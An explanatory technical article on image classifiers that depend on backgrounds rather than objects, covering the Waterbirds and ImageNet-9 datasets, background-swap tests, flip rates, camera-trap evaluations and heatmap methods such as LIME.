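# Image classifiers that rely on the background: diagnosis and remedies

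## How a classifier comes to depend on the background

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as species of animal or types of vehicle. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. The labels name the object but don't show where it is in the picture. If a class of object usually appears in the same kind of place, the network can learn to predict the class from the place, which is called background dependence. A classifier with this problem scores well on familiar pictures but fails when the object appears somewhere else.

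The usual illustration is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a very low error on such photographs with the rule "green means cow, beige means camel", but it will then misclassify an ordinary cow on a sandy beach. A commercial labelling service had already failed in much this way when Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested it on photographs of cows for *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. Another seaside picture got "mammal" but not "cow". These are too few photographs to show how often such failures happen.

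### Why training favours any cue that predicts the label

Standard training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation, picks the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ training images as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. Every image counts equally, and the formula doesn't depend on why a prediction is correct. Training therefore gives weight to any cue that lowers the average penalty, whether it comes from the animal or the grass.

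Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example where the unreliable cue gets nearly all the weight. Suppose $Y$ equals a cause $X_1$ plus random noise of variance 10, and $X_2$ is a by-product of $Y$, equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. A least-squares fit of $Y$ on both gives $X_1$ a weight of 1/11 and $X_2$ a weight of 10/11. This is the best predictor for these data, because $X_2$ tracks $Y$ more closely than $X_1$ does. But if $X_2$ stops tracking $Y$, the error of this predictor can grow without limit, while a predictor that uses only $X_1$ is no worse than before.

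The usual way of testing a classifier doesn't reveal the problem. Researchers commonly shuffle their images and set some aside at random for the test, so cows appear on grass in the test images just as they do in the training images. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. A spurious cue is therefore a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not where people will use the classifier.

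### Waterbirds: a dataset with the fault built in

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem under controlled conditions. They used bird photographs with masks that mark which pixels belong to the bird, cut out each bird, and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl form the class "waterbird", and all other species form the class "landbird". In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background and 5% on the other one.

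A group is the set of all images that share one class and one type of background. Waterbirds has four groups, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists their sizes. The two common pairings of class and background are the majority groups, and the two rare pairings are the minority groups.

| Group | Training images | Share of the set | Result of a rule that uses only the background |
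|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | all right |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | all right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | all wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | all wrong |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water, and "landbird" otherwise, gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95%) but all 240 minority images wrong. The rule looks good by average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it handles worst, is zero.

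Trained networks start out close to this rule. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network of that period, whose weights came from earlier training on other photographs, and continued with standard training on Waterbirds. After one pass through the data it scored 93.8% on average on the test images and 6.7% on the worst group. After 300 passes the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the network classified every training image correctly, minority images included, so it had fitted the exceptions without acquiring a rule that carried over to new ones. (The average barely registers this because the authors weight each group by its share of the training set. Total failure on waterbirds on land would cost 1.2 points.)

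These figures depend on the training recipe. Roder and Schweighofer, who also used a ResNet-50 but with a different stopping criterion, measured 74.9% accuracy on the worst group. When they left the 240 minority images, 5% of the training set, out of training, it fell to 33.4%. Because it didn't fall to zero, the network must still have used some information from the bird, even though the background separated the two classes perfectly in training. Waterbirds remains a common benchmark, but the original has labelling errors, so gaps of a point or two between methods on it deserve some caution. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a corrected version.

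### What makes the background an easy cue

The formula for standard training explains why a network may use the background, but not why it so often relies on the background over the bird, which predicts the label better. Part of the reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules even when more complex ones would do as well or better.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how strong this tendency can be. Each image in one experiment had a handwritten digit above a vehicle, with a zero always paired with a car and a one with a truck. A network that had only the vehicles to go on reached 95.4% accuracy, yet four standard networks trained on the pairs relied entirely on the digit. Their accuracy fell to chance when the digits were swapped at random between test images, but did not change when the vehicles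 were swapped.

The networks preferred the simpler feature even when it made them less accurate. Shah and colleagues define simplicity by the number of straight pieces the boundary needs. In a second, purely numerical dataset, a single straight cut through one feature classified 95% of cases correctly, while other features allowed 100% but needed a boundary with several pieces. The networks relied on the simple feature and stopped at about 95%. When the researchers removed that feature, the networks reached 100%, so they had been capable of learning the more accurate rule.

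The idea that grass or water is "simple" in this sense is a hypothesis, as Shah and colleagues say. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The 33.4% on Waterbirds without minority images also suggests that the preference for simple features is only partial, at least in a pretrained network.

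A more recent account treats the choice between cues as a matter of cost. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule $p$ has a fixed cost $L(p)$, the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and a running cost $D(p)$, the extra bits per image needed to correct its wrong or uncertain predictions. With $N$ training images the total is $L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$. A cheap background rule wins at first, and the object rule overtakes it once

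$$N > \frac{L(\text{object}) - L(\text{background})}{D(\text{background}) - D(\text{object})}$$

A rough calculation for Waterbirds, not taken from the paper, shows the sizes involved. If the bird fully determines the label, the object rule needs no further bits to specify the labels. A background rule that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits per image to correct its errors, or some 1,370 bits over 4,795 images. The object rule therefore gives the shorter total description only if describing it takes less than 1,370 bits more than describing the background rule. That is about 170 characters of plain text, which is very little for everything that separates pelicans and puffins from woodpeckers and wrens. Earlier training helps because the description only has to cover what the network doesn't already contain. Doubling the number of images doubles the 1,370-bit limit, and raising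 the share of exceptions from 5% to 20% increases it even more, to about 3,460 bits for the same 4,795 images.

On this account, more data does not always help. Once a dataset is large enough, it can become worthwhile for the classifier to encode complicated cues that identify particular environments, and these fail in a new environment just as grass does. Marty and colleagues confirmed the predicted switches between cues on coloured handwritten digits with small watermarks, so the dataset sizes at which they happen for photographs are still unknown.

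The size of the background also matters, plausibly because a ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions in the image before the final layer. If a bird covers a tenth of the frame, most of those positions describe lake or forest. Roder and Schweighofer assert that backgrounds often dominate the image, but they do not test the effect.

A classifier is also more likely to depend on the background when backgrounds vary little. Waterbirds has only two kinds of land scene and two kinds of water scene, and a fixed wildlife camera records nearly the same scene behind every animal. A network can tell a few near-constant scenes apart by colour or coarse texture, so a rule based on the background stays simple. More varied surroundings make that rule less accurate or longer to describe. Marty and colleagues therefore expect that with more diverse training environments, a network will need fewer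 images to adopt a rule based on the object instead.

### Reliance on the background when the object would suffice

These explanations don't fully account for why a network keeps using the background once it can classify the birds themselves. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, while the background points to the wrong label 5% of the time. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) investigates this question using tasks that remove every obvious reason to rely on the background. In these tasks, the object features predict the label perfectly, and a linear boundary is enough to separate the classes. The background has only two values, is sometimes wrong, and is unrelated to the object's details within each class.

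In the simplest version of such a task, each image has an object feature of +1 or −1 and a background of +1 or −1. The boundary with the widest margin to the nearest training points ignores the background, however rare the minority groups are. But when the researchers replaced the ±1 object feature with real handwritten digits, the same kind of classifier failed, and it failed worse the more closely the background had matched the label in training. They traced the difference to two imbalances in the data.

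One is geometric skew. Real objects vary, and the more images a classifier has to get right by a fixed margin, the larger the weights it needs. (The authors observed this and took it as given; they suspect that larger samples contain more odd cases.) A few minority images therefore need much smaller object weights than the whole dataset does. The widest-margin classifier is also the one with the smallest weights, and the economical solution is to let the background handle the majority and to add just enough weight on the object to rescue the exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the object weights needed for the minority images alone, divided by the size needed for all images. For a background of ±1, the weight $w$ on the background satisfies

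$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r$ is 0.01, $w$ is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then shifts the classifier's score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an image with a margin of 1. If the minority images are as demanding as the full set, $r$ is 1 and the background gets no weight.

Statistical skew comes from training itself. In the first steps all images have about the same loss, so each contributes about equally to the weight updates. When the background agrees with the label in 95% of images, the background's weight gets a net update of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 per step, compared with zero when the two are unrelated. Later steps can undo this, but the corrections are weak because most images by then have a small loss. The background's share of the score shrinks roughly as $1/\ln t$ with training time $t$, so halving its share at a thousand steps takes about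 a million steps.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made a dataset in which every image appeared once with a matching cue and once with a contrary one. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry did not change. Networks trained on the unbalanced dataset still relied more on the cue than those trained on the balanced one. This held for digits and for small colour photographs in which the cue was a coloured line.

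The proofs cover only linear classifiers, and the authors expect further mechanisms in deep networks on harder tasks. They leave open whether one remedy can address them all. Their duplication experiment gives a reason to doubt it. If copying images does not change the geometry, then repeating the 56 waterbirds on land until they match the majority in number should correct the statistical skew but not the geometric one. New photographs of waterbirds on land could reduce both.

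### Spurious cues and useful context

Some use of the background is sensible. *Adaptive Contextual Perception* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2023) gives the example of a keyboard so blurred that it looks like a white blob on its own but is recognizable in an office. Habitat helps in the same way with a blurred animal, since a pale smudge over open sea is more likely to be a gull than a woodpecker. A cue is spurious when its association with the label does not hold where people use the classifier, so the same habitat can be useful context in a survey of one lake and a spurious cue for a classifier meant to work across a continent.

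How much the background should count also depends on how clear the object is. In the Waterbirds training set, water lies behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, so a water background multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19. That factor should not change the answer if the bird's own features favour "landbird" by a thousand to one, but it should if blur has reduced those odds to two to one. In the Waterbirds test set, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the factor is 1 and a classifier should ignore the background even when the bird is blurred.

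Networks do not get this balance right by default. Ying and colleagues trained 340 networks on objects pasted over coloured or natural backgrounds, some in the standard way and others with methods meant to reduce background dependence. They tested each network on clear objects with mismatched backgrounds and on corrupted objects with their usual backgrounds. Networks that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 for the coloured backgrounds and −0.88 for the natural ones. Ying and colleagues would keep a small weight on the background because a classifier that ignores it completely loses accuracy on blurred or half-hidden objects in familiar places.

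## Testing a classifier by changing the background

Researchers measure how much a trained classifier relies on the background by keeping the object fixed and changing what is behind it. A classifier that relies on the object should give the same answer each time. However, cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere leaves traces in the image, and the classifier may react to those rather than to the new background.

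### ImageNet-9: the same objects on other backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a dataset called ImageNet-9 from part of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes that most researchers at the time used to train and compare image classifiers. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

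The researchers kept only photographs with a single box marking the object. They used GrabCut, an outline-tracing algorithm, to separate the object from its surroundings, then filled the hole by repeating a strip of the remaining background across the image. They avoided neural networks that paint in missing regions, because such a network might have learned to fill a gap on a flower with an insect. Finally, they pasted each object onto the background of a different photograph and removed bad cut-outs from the test images by hand.

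Two versions matter most. In the same-class swap, a bird gets the background of another bird photograph. In the random swap, it gets a background from any of the nine classes, so the background no longer carries information about the label. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between them:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same-class swap}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random swap}}$$

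The test also works for classifiers with 1,000 outputs. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) converts their outputs by adding up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belong to each of the test's nine classes.

### Why the same-class swap is the control

Comparing the random swap with the same-class swap, rather than with the untouched photograph, separates the effect of the background from the effect of the editing. A ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs scored 86.0% on the photographs and 53.6% after the random swap, a loss of 32.4 points. But its accuracy also fell by 12.2 points after the same-class swap, although the new background still suited the class. Rough edges and remnants of the old background around the outline probably explain much of that smaller loss. Both swaps have these flaws, so subtracting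 one loss from the other cancels them and leaves a background gap of 20.2 points.

The same-class swap is an imperfect control because classes as broad as "bird" and "vehicle" cover many kinds of scene. A swap can put a penguin in a forest or a boat on a motorway. Some of the 12.2 points may therefore also reflect background dependence, in which case the gap understates that dependence.

Without a control, the measured drop in accuracy depends heavily on what the tester puts behind the object. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) replaced backgrounds with plain white or with textures. On VOC12, a set of photographs of everyday objects, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on white and to 46% on textures. Neither replacement shows any setting, so the 29-point difference between them must come from something else, such as the texture distracting the network from the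 object.

A more direct control is to paste each object back onto its own surroundings. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, did this with objects from Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of everyday scenes with outlines around the objects. He set aside any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 objects changed by more than eight when the only difference was the pasting. Of 20 classifiers, two failed this check on one set of photographs and six on another, so sensitivity to pasting is fairly common even among modern networks. (The check compares totals. A classifier that lost 30 objects and gained 30 others would pass.)

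### What a background gap means

Xiao and colleagues found a gap of 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on the whole of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for five trained only on photographs of the nine classes. A ResNet-50 trained on images with randomly swapped backgrounds scored 71.3% and 71.5% on the two tests, a gap of about zero, as it should be for a network that does not rely on the background.

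The gap is a difference between two accuracies, and it helps to look at both. These are the figures for one type of network, ResNet-50, with three sets of training data:

| Training data | Photographs | Same-class swap | Random swap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 (45,405 images) | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |
| Nine classes, about four times as many images | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
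| All of ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |

The network trained on all of ImageNet has a smaller gap (last column) than the one trained on the larger nine-class set, mainly because it did worse on the same-class swap, by 7.6 points. On the random swap, it was only 0.7 points better. It depends less on the background in the sense that it gains less from a suitable one, but it is barely more accurate when the background is unusual. A small gap does not imply high accuracy, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap at all.

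Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet gave smaller gaps. When they divided the same photographs into 144 classes instead of nine, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points. When they trained on subsets ranging from a quarter as many images as ImageNet-9 to four times as many, accuracy rose on every test, but the gap stayed large and almost unchanged. This is slightly at odds with the table, where the gap fell from 20.2 to 14.3, which is still large, with roughly four times the data but a different selection of photographs.

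The choice of baseline can also change which network looks better. In *LeVLJEPA* (2026), the image encoder of that name loses 17.2 points between the original photographs and the random swap, while SigLIP, an established rival, loses 18.1. Measured from the same-class swap, SigLIP loses slightly less, at 11.1 points compared with LeVLJEPA's 11.3.

### Results for single images

Average accuracy can hide changes in both directions, so Xiao and colleagues also checked the results for each photograph. Networks trained on ordinary photographs classified about 35% of the images correctly with the original background but incorrectly with a random one. The researchers describe these images as requiring their background. Only around 3% of the images were misclassified with the original background but classified correctly with a random one.

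The 35% compares edited images with unedited ones, so an object that a network lost because of a ragged outline counts as one that needed its background. The net loss of 32 points is the same uncontrolled loss as before, and the same-class swap accounts for 12 of those points. Comparing the two swaps image by image would avoid this miscounting. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does so by matching images that show the same cut-out in the same place and at the same size.

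Xiao and colleagues then searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the network output the background's class instead of the object's. Some backgrounds caused this error for many objects. One insect background led a ResNet-50 to classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

The 87.5% is a worst-case figure, and such figures tend to rise as the search covers more backgrounds. Suppose each background had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the answer for a given object, independently of the others. A search through 2,000 backgrounds would then succeed for 86% of objects. The real chances were clearly higher for some backgrounds, but the figure is better evidence of what a long search can find than of how often a classifier fails in use.

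### The flip rate

A flip rate lies between the average and the worst case. The tester chooses $K$ backgrounds, pastes each of $n$ objects onto all of them, and counts the objects whose prediction doesn't stay the same:

$$F_K = \frac{\text{number of objects with at least two different predictions across the } K \text{ backgrounds}}{n}$$

An invented example uses five birds from the two Waterbirds classes and four backgrounds. W stands for a prediction of "waterbird" and L for "landbird".

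| Bird | Lake | Ocean | Broadleaf forest | Bamboo | Changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull (waterbird) | W | W | W | W | no |
| Duck (waterbird) | W | W | L | L | yes |
| Cormorant (waterbird) | L | L | L | L | no |
| Woodpecker (landbird) | L | L | L | L | no |
| Wren (landbird) | W | W | L | L | yes |

The classifier's prediction changes with the background for two of the five birds, so the flip rate is 40%. Overall accuracy is 12 out of 20, or 60%. On backgrounds that match the class, accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%, so the background gap is 80 − 60 = 20 points. The classifier gets the cormorant wrong on every background and its prediction never flips, so it has some difficulty with cormorants that doesn't depend on the background.

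A flip rate can't replace accuracy, because a classifier that answers "landbird" to everything has a flip rate of zero. Together, the two measures distinguish objects that the classifier gets wrong only on certain backgrounds from objects that it always gets wrong.

Like the background gap, a flip rate needs a control. In the table, no bird's prediction changes between lake and ocean or between forest and bamboo, so the changes follow the type of scene. If the duck's prediction had changed between lake and ocean, the cause could have been the pasting, or the duck could have been so close to the boundary between the classes that any small disturbance would change the prediction. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) includes such a control when testing vision-language models on Waterbirds. It compares swaps between land and water with swaps within the same type.

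The control must also use the same number of backgrounds as the test. If each background has an independent 5% chance of changing a prediction for incidental reasons, the prediction will flip for about 10% of objects with two backgrounds and 40% with ten. Flip rates from tests with different $K$ are therefore not comparable.

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) describe the closest published measure, which concerns neighbouring objects instead of backgrounds. They erased one object at a time from COCO photographs. A keyboard classifier should score a desk with a keyboard and no monitor higher than the same desk with a monitor and no keyboard. The classifier broke this rule for at least one erased neighbour in 34% of images, averaged over the classes. The figure was 24% when they used the average score over all the neighbours they could erase.

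### Which backgrounds to try

Random backgrounds give a fair average but mix mild changes with drastic ones. *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* (2022) points out that it is hard to control how well a replacement scene suits the object. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) graded this fit by ranking background scenes according to how closely each scene's original ImageNet class resembled the pasted object's class, as measured by the final-layer weights of ten classifiers. In all 35 networks they tested, accuracy declined as the background became less related, with a drop of 9 to 19 points between the most and least related scenes. Objects were pasted into even the most closely related scenes, so the comparison controls for the effect of pasting.

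The decline was an average over backgrounds, and nature scenes accounted for most of it. On some backgrounds, more often human surroundings such as rooms and streets, accuracy rose as the match got worse. The shape of the curve also depended on the definition of "related", and it was qualitatively different when Bersch and colleagues ranked the scenes by the position of their classes in a dictionary-like hierarchy.

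To guard against the problem with worst cases, Li used 20 classifiers to find the hardest way of assigning eight types of background to eight types of object, then tested 20 other classifiers on new photographs. The 14 that passed the pasting check scored 43.7% on the hard assignment and 50.3% on random assignments of the same objects and backgrounds. The 6.6-point drop is modest compared with 87.5%, but it appeared with classifiers and photographs that were not used to choose the hard assignment.

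Most of that drop came from a few objects. Among the classifiers that made the choice, accuracy on an aeroplane was 51 points lower in front of a building than on plain grey, but only 4 points lower in clouds. For dogs, no background changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. A single gap or flip rate for a whole classifier can therefore be misleading, so it makes sense to report results for each class.

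### Classifiers that see only the background

A complementary test removes the object and keeps the background. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on images without objects and then tested them on ordinary photographs. The networks classified between 42% and 49% of the photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds alone contain a good deal of information about the class.

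It is hard to remove every trace of an object from an image. When the researchers blacked out only the object, its silhouette remained, and a network trained on such images reached 71% accuracy on others of the same kind. Filling the whole bounding box hides the object's outline but not its size. A network trained only on objects against black, and so never on scenes, still scored about 23% on images with the object removed. Sehwag and colleagues also note that annotators sometimes mark only some of the ants in a picture, which leaves ants in the "background".

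A network that can classify backgrounds doesn't necessarily rely on them when the object is in view. Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were also better at classifying backgrounds alone, but tended to have smaller background gaps. Testing for reliance therefore requires swapping backgrounds, because accuracy on backgrounds alone shows only that the cue is available.

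The backgrounds in PlantVillage contain a cue that a classifier could use, even though they show no habitat. The dataset has 54,305 photographs of single leaves, each on a plain grey or black surface, sorted into 38 classes of crop and disease. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) trained a simple classifier on only eight pixels from each image, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. It got 49.0% right, against a chance level of 2.6%. As a check, he did the same with handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds, where the classifier got 11.7% right against a chance level of 10%.

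Noyan attributes the result to capture bias, meaning differences in lighting, camera or collecting habits between the sessions in which people photographed each class. Capture bias affects the leaf as well as the surface behind it, so he doubts that removing the background would fix the problem. His own evidence for this is weaker. The blurriness of an image predicted its class with 11.7% accuracy, and with 10.0% after he removed the background, but PlantVillage's classes differ so much in size that always naming the largest one would also beat the 2.6% expected from random guessing. Earlier work that he cites is more persuasive, because a network that scored 99% on PlantVillage scored only 31% on photographs from elsewhere, whereas removing the backgrounds within PlantVillage had lowered accuracy by less than one point.

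The eight-pixel result shows what a classifier could exploit, and the next step is to test a network trained on whole leaves. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, did this on 15 of the classes, with a network whose training had included leaves on black and on random backgrounds. It scored 98.97% on the original photographs, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. They compare the last figure with a chance level of 6.7%, but always naming the largest class would score 15.5%. They also suspect that leaf outlines remained visible in the background images. On balance, the network depended little on the background. It is unclear how much the training on altered backgrounds contributed, because they do not report these three scores for the network before that training.

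### Tests on seen and unseen locations

Pasted images are artificial, and most users want to know how a classifier performs in a real new place. Researchers can test this with fixed wildlife cameras by training the classifier on photographs from some cameras and testing it on photographs from others. They must divide the data by camera instead of shuffling all the images together.

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 photographs from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They kept nine cameras for testing and one for deciding when to stop training. At the other ten, they trained on photographs from even days and tested on photographs from odd days, so this second test used new pictures of places the network had been trained on. Much the same animals lived around all the cameras, and the two test sets had a similar mix of species.

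| Share of animals misclassified | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points |

The error rate more than doubled at new cameras. Cropping the images around the animal halved the increase in percentage points, which is consistent with the classifier relying on the background, but the error rate on cropped images still more than doubled. Some of the remaining increase may come from the strip of scenery left around the animal. Cameras also differ in lighting, angle and type of flash, which change how the animal itself looks. Testing at new locations therefore gives a realistic estimate of how much accuracy drops, but it can't show how much of the drop is due to the background.

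Adding more photographs from the same cameras helped little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images per camera, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues also estimate that a species needs 20 times as many training examples to reach a given error rate at new cameras as at familiar ones (10,000 instead of 500). This estimate is rough because it comes from straight lines fitted to very scattered points.

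The test is harder to interpret when the new images come from farther away. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, note that using a classifier in another region introduces new backgrounds and unfamiliar species at once. A species that was not in the training data will be misclassified whatever the background.

### Telling background dependence from other faults

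A classifier can be unreliable for reasons unrelated to the background. Researchers can distinguish many of these cases from reliance on the background by comparing the classifier's performance on familiar and new backgrounds, or by training the same network several times with different random starting weights and a different order of images.

| What the tests show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Right on familiar backgrounds, wrong on new ones, in every training run | Background dependence |
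| Wrong on both, and a rare class varies from run to run | Too few examples of the class |
| Wrong on both, with the same two classes confused in every run | A hard class, or faulty labels |
| Right on the photograph, wrong after pasting the object back onto its own surroundings | An editing artefact |

Repeated training works as a check because the photographs stay the same between runs. If a photograph of a rare species is classified correctly in three runs and incorrectly in two, the background can't explain the difference. A tester can compare this variation with the flip rate. When predictions vary as much between runs as between backgrounds, the classifier's predictions for that class are simply unstable, and almost any disturbance will change them. Small test sets exaggerate the effect, since with 20 test images of a class, one changed prediction moves its accuracy by 5 points.

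Comparing a network trained on half of the examples with one trained on all of them helps to tell a shortage of examples from a hard class. If accuracy on familiar backgrounds is still rising, more photographs should help. If it has levelled off, the remaining errors can show whether the classes look alike. Most of the remaining errors of Molhi and colleagues' network were between tomato diseases with similar symptoms, such as early blight and target spot. Bobcats also look like cats, whatever the background. In one of Beery and colleagues' sequences, a network given only the cropped animal classified a bobcat as a cat in all three frames, with an average confidence of 0.82.

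Failure on a new background is strong evidence of background dependence but doesn't prove that the classifier learned a spurious cue. In Li's test, aeroplanes against buildings were the most damaging of all 64 combinations, even though buildings appear in 37% of COCO's photographs of aeroplanes. (His classifiers trained mainly on ImageNet, where the share may differ.) Perhaps windows and ledges make the outline of a wing hard to pick out. Trying several backgrounds of the same type, some cluttered and some plain, would help to separate the effect of clutter from that of context.

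Changing the background can also rule it out as the cause of an error. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) studied photographs that were badly misclassified by object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. A shark, for example, was labelled as an aeroplane. The researchers moved the objects onto six new backgrounds, including forest, road and sky. The detector's probabilities barely changed, so the researchers looked for the cause in the objects themselves.

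An error that persists on a plain background is harder to interpret. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) compares networks that label every pixel, trained on data where object and background matched either 95% or 50% of the time. The networks trained on the 95% data could confuse objects more often even when a uniform colour replaced the background at test time. A strong correlation in training can apparently make a network worse at recognising the object itself, and removing the background doesn't fix that.

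A classifier can also have several faults at once. Beery and colleagues' network misclassified 41% of animals at new cameras, but it already misclassified about 19% at familiar ones. Even a remedy that made new locations as easy as familiar ones would leave an error rate of about 19%.

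## Finding background dependence without altered images

To run the tests in the previous section, someone has to suspect the background already, and then draw masks, sort the images by type of background or collect photographs from a new place. A developer who has only a trained network and its labelled images can still look for clues, either in the pixels that influence a prediction or in the images that the network treats differently from the rest of their class. These searches take little work, but they can wrongly suggest that the network relies on the background or fail to detect that it does.

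### Heatmaps of influential regions

A heatmap colours an image according to how much each part contributed to the network's output for a chosen class. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that works for any classifier, because it only needs the outputs. An algorithm first divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. Finally, it gives each patch $j$ a weight $w_j$, chosen to make this sum as small as possible:

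$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_j\Bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the probability of the chosen class for copy $z$, $w_0$ is a constant, and $z_j$ is 1 if patch $j$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. The factor $\pi(z)$ makes copies that are close to the original count more. The map shows the patches with the largest positive weights.

Suppose a photograph of a duck has only two patches, the bird and the lake. The network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.8 with the bird greyed out, 0.3 with the lake greyed out and 0.2 with both greyed out. The fit gives the lake a weight of 0.6 and the bird a weight of 0.1, so the map highlights the lake.

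Other methods use the network's internal computations. The simplest calculates how much the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly. A variant called SmoothGrad averages this over many noisy copies of the image.

A map of patches can't show a cue that is spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The colour cast of a particular wildlife camera would be just as hard to see on the map. Greyed-out patches are also unlike anything in the training images, so the grey itself may affect the network's output, as a plain white background may.

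### The husky and wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether such maps help people notice one. They hand-picked 20 training photographs with snow behind every wolf and none behind any husky, then trained a linear classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception image network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

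The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with their heatmaps and answered the same questions again.

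| | Before the heatmaps | After the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps clearly helped, but the conditions were favourable. Both errors suggested that snow was the cause, and 12 students had already named it without a map. The classifier relied almost entirely on snow, which is easy to recognise in a highlighted patch. No comparison group answered twice without seeing maps, so a second look at the pictures may explain some of the change. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the sample was small.

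### Whether a map reveals an unsuspected cue

A developer who suspects nothing faces a harder task than those students. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this case with hand and knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a cue to the training images of one class: a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network reliant if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% did, whichever cue was added.

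They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. When a reliant network was given an image with the tag, its heatmap resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On the dog photographs, the similarity scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 across four heatmap methods. With the blurred background, the best score was only 0.35.

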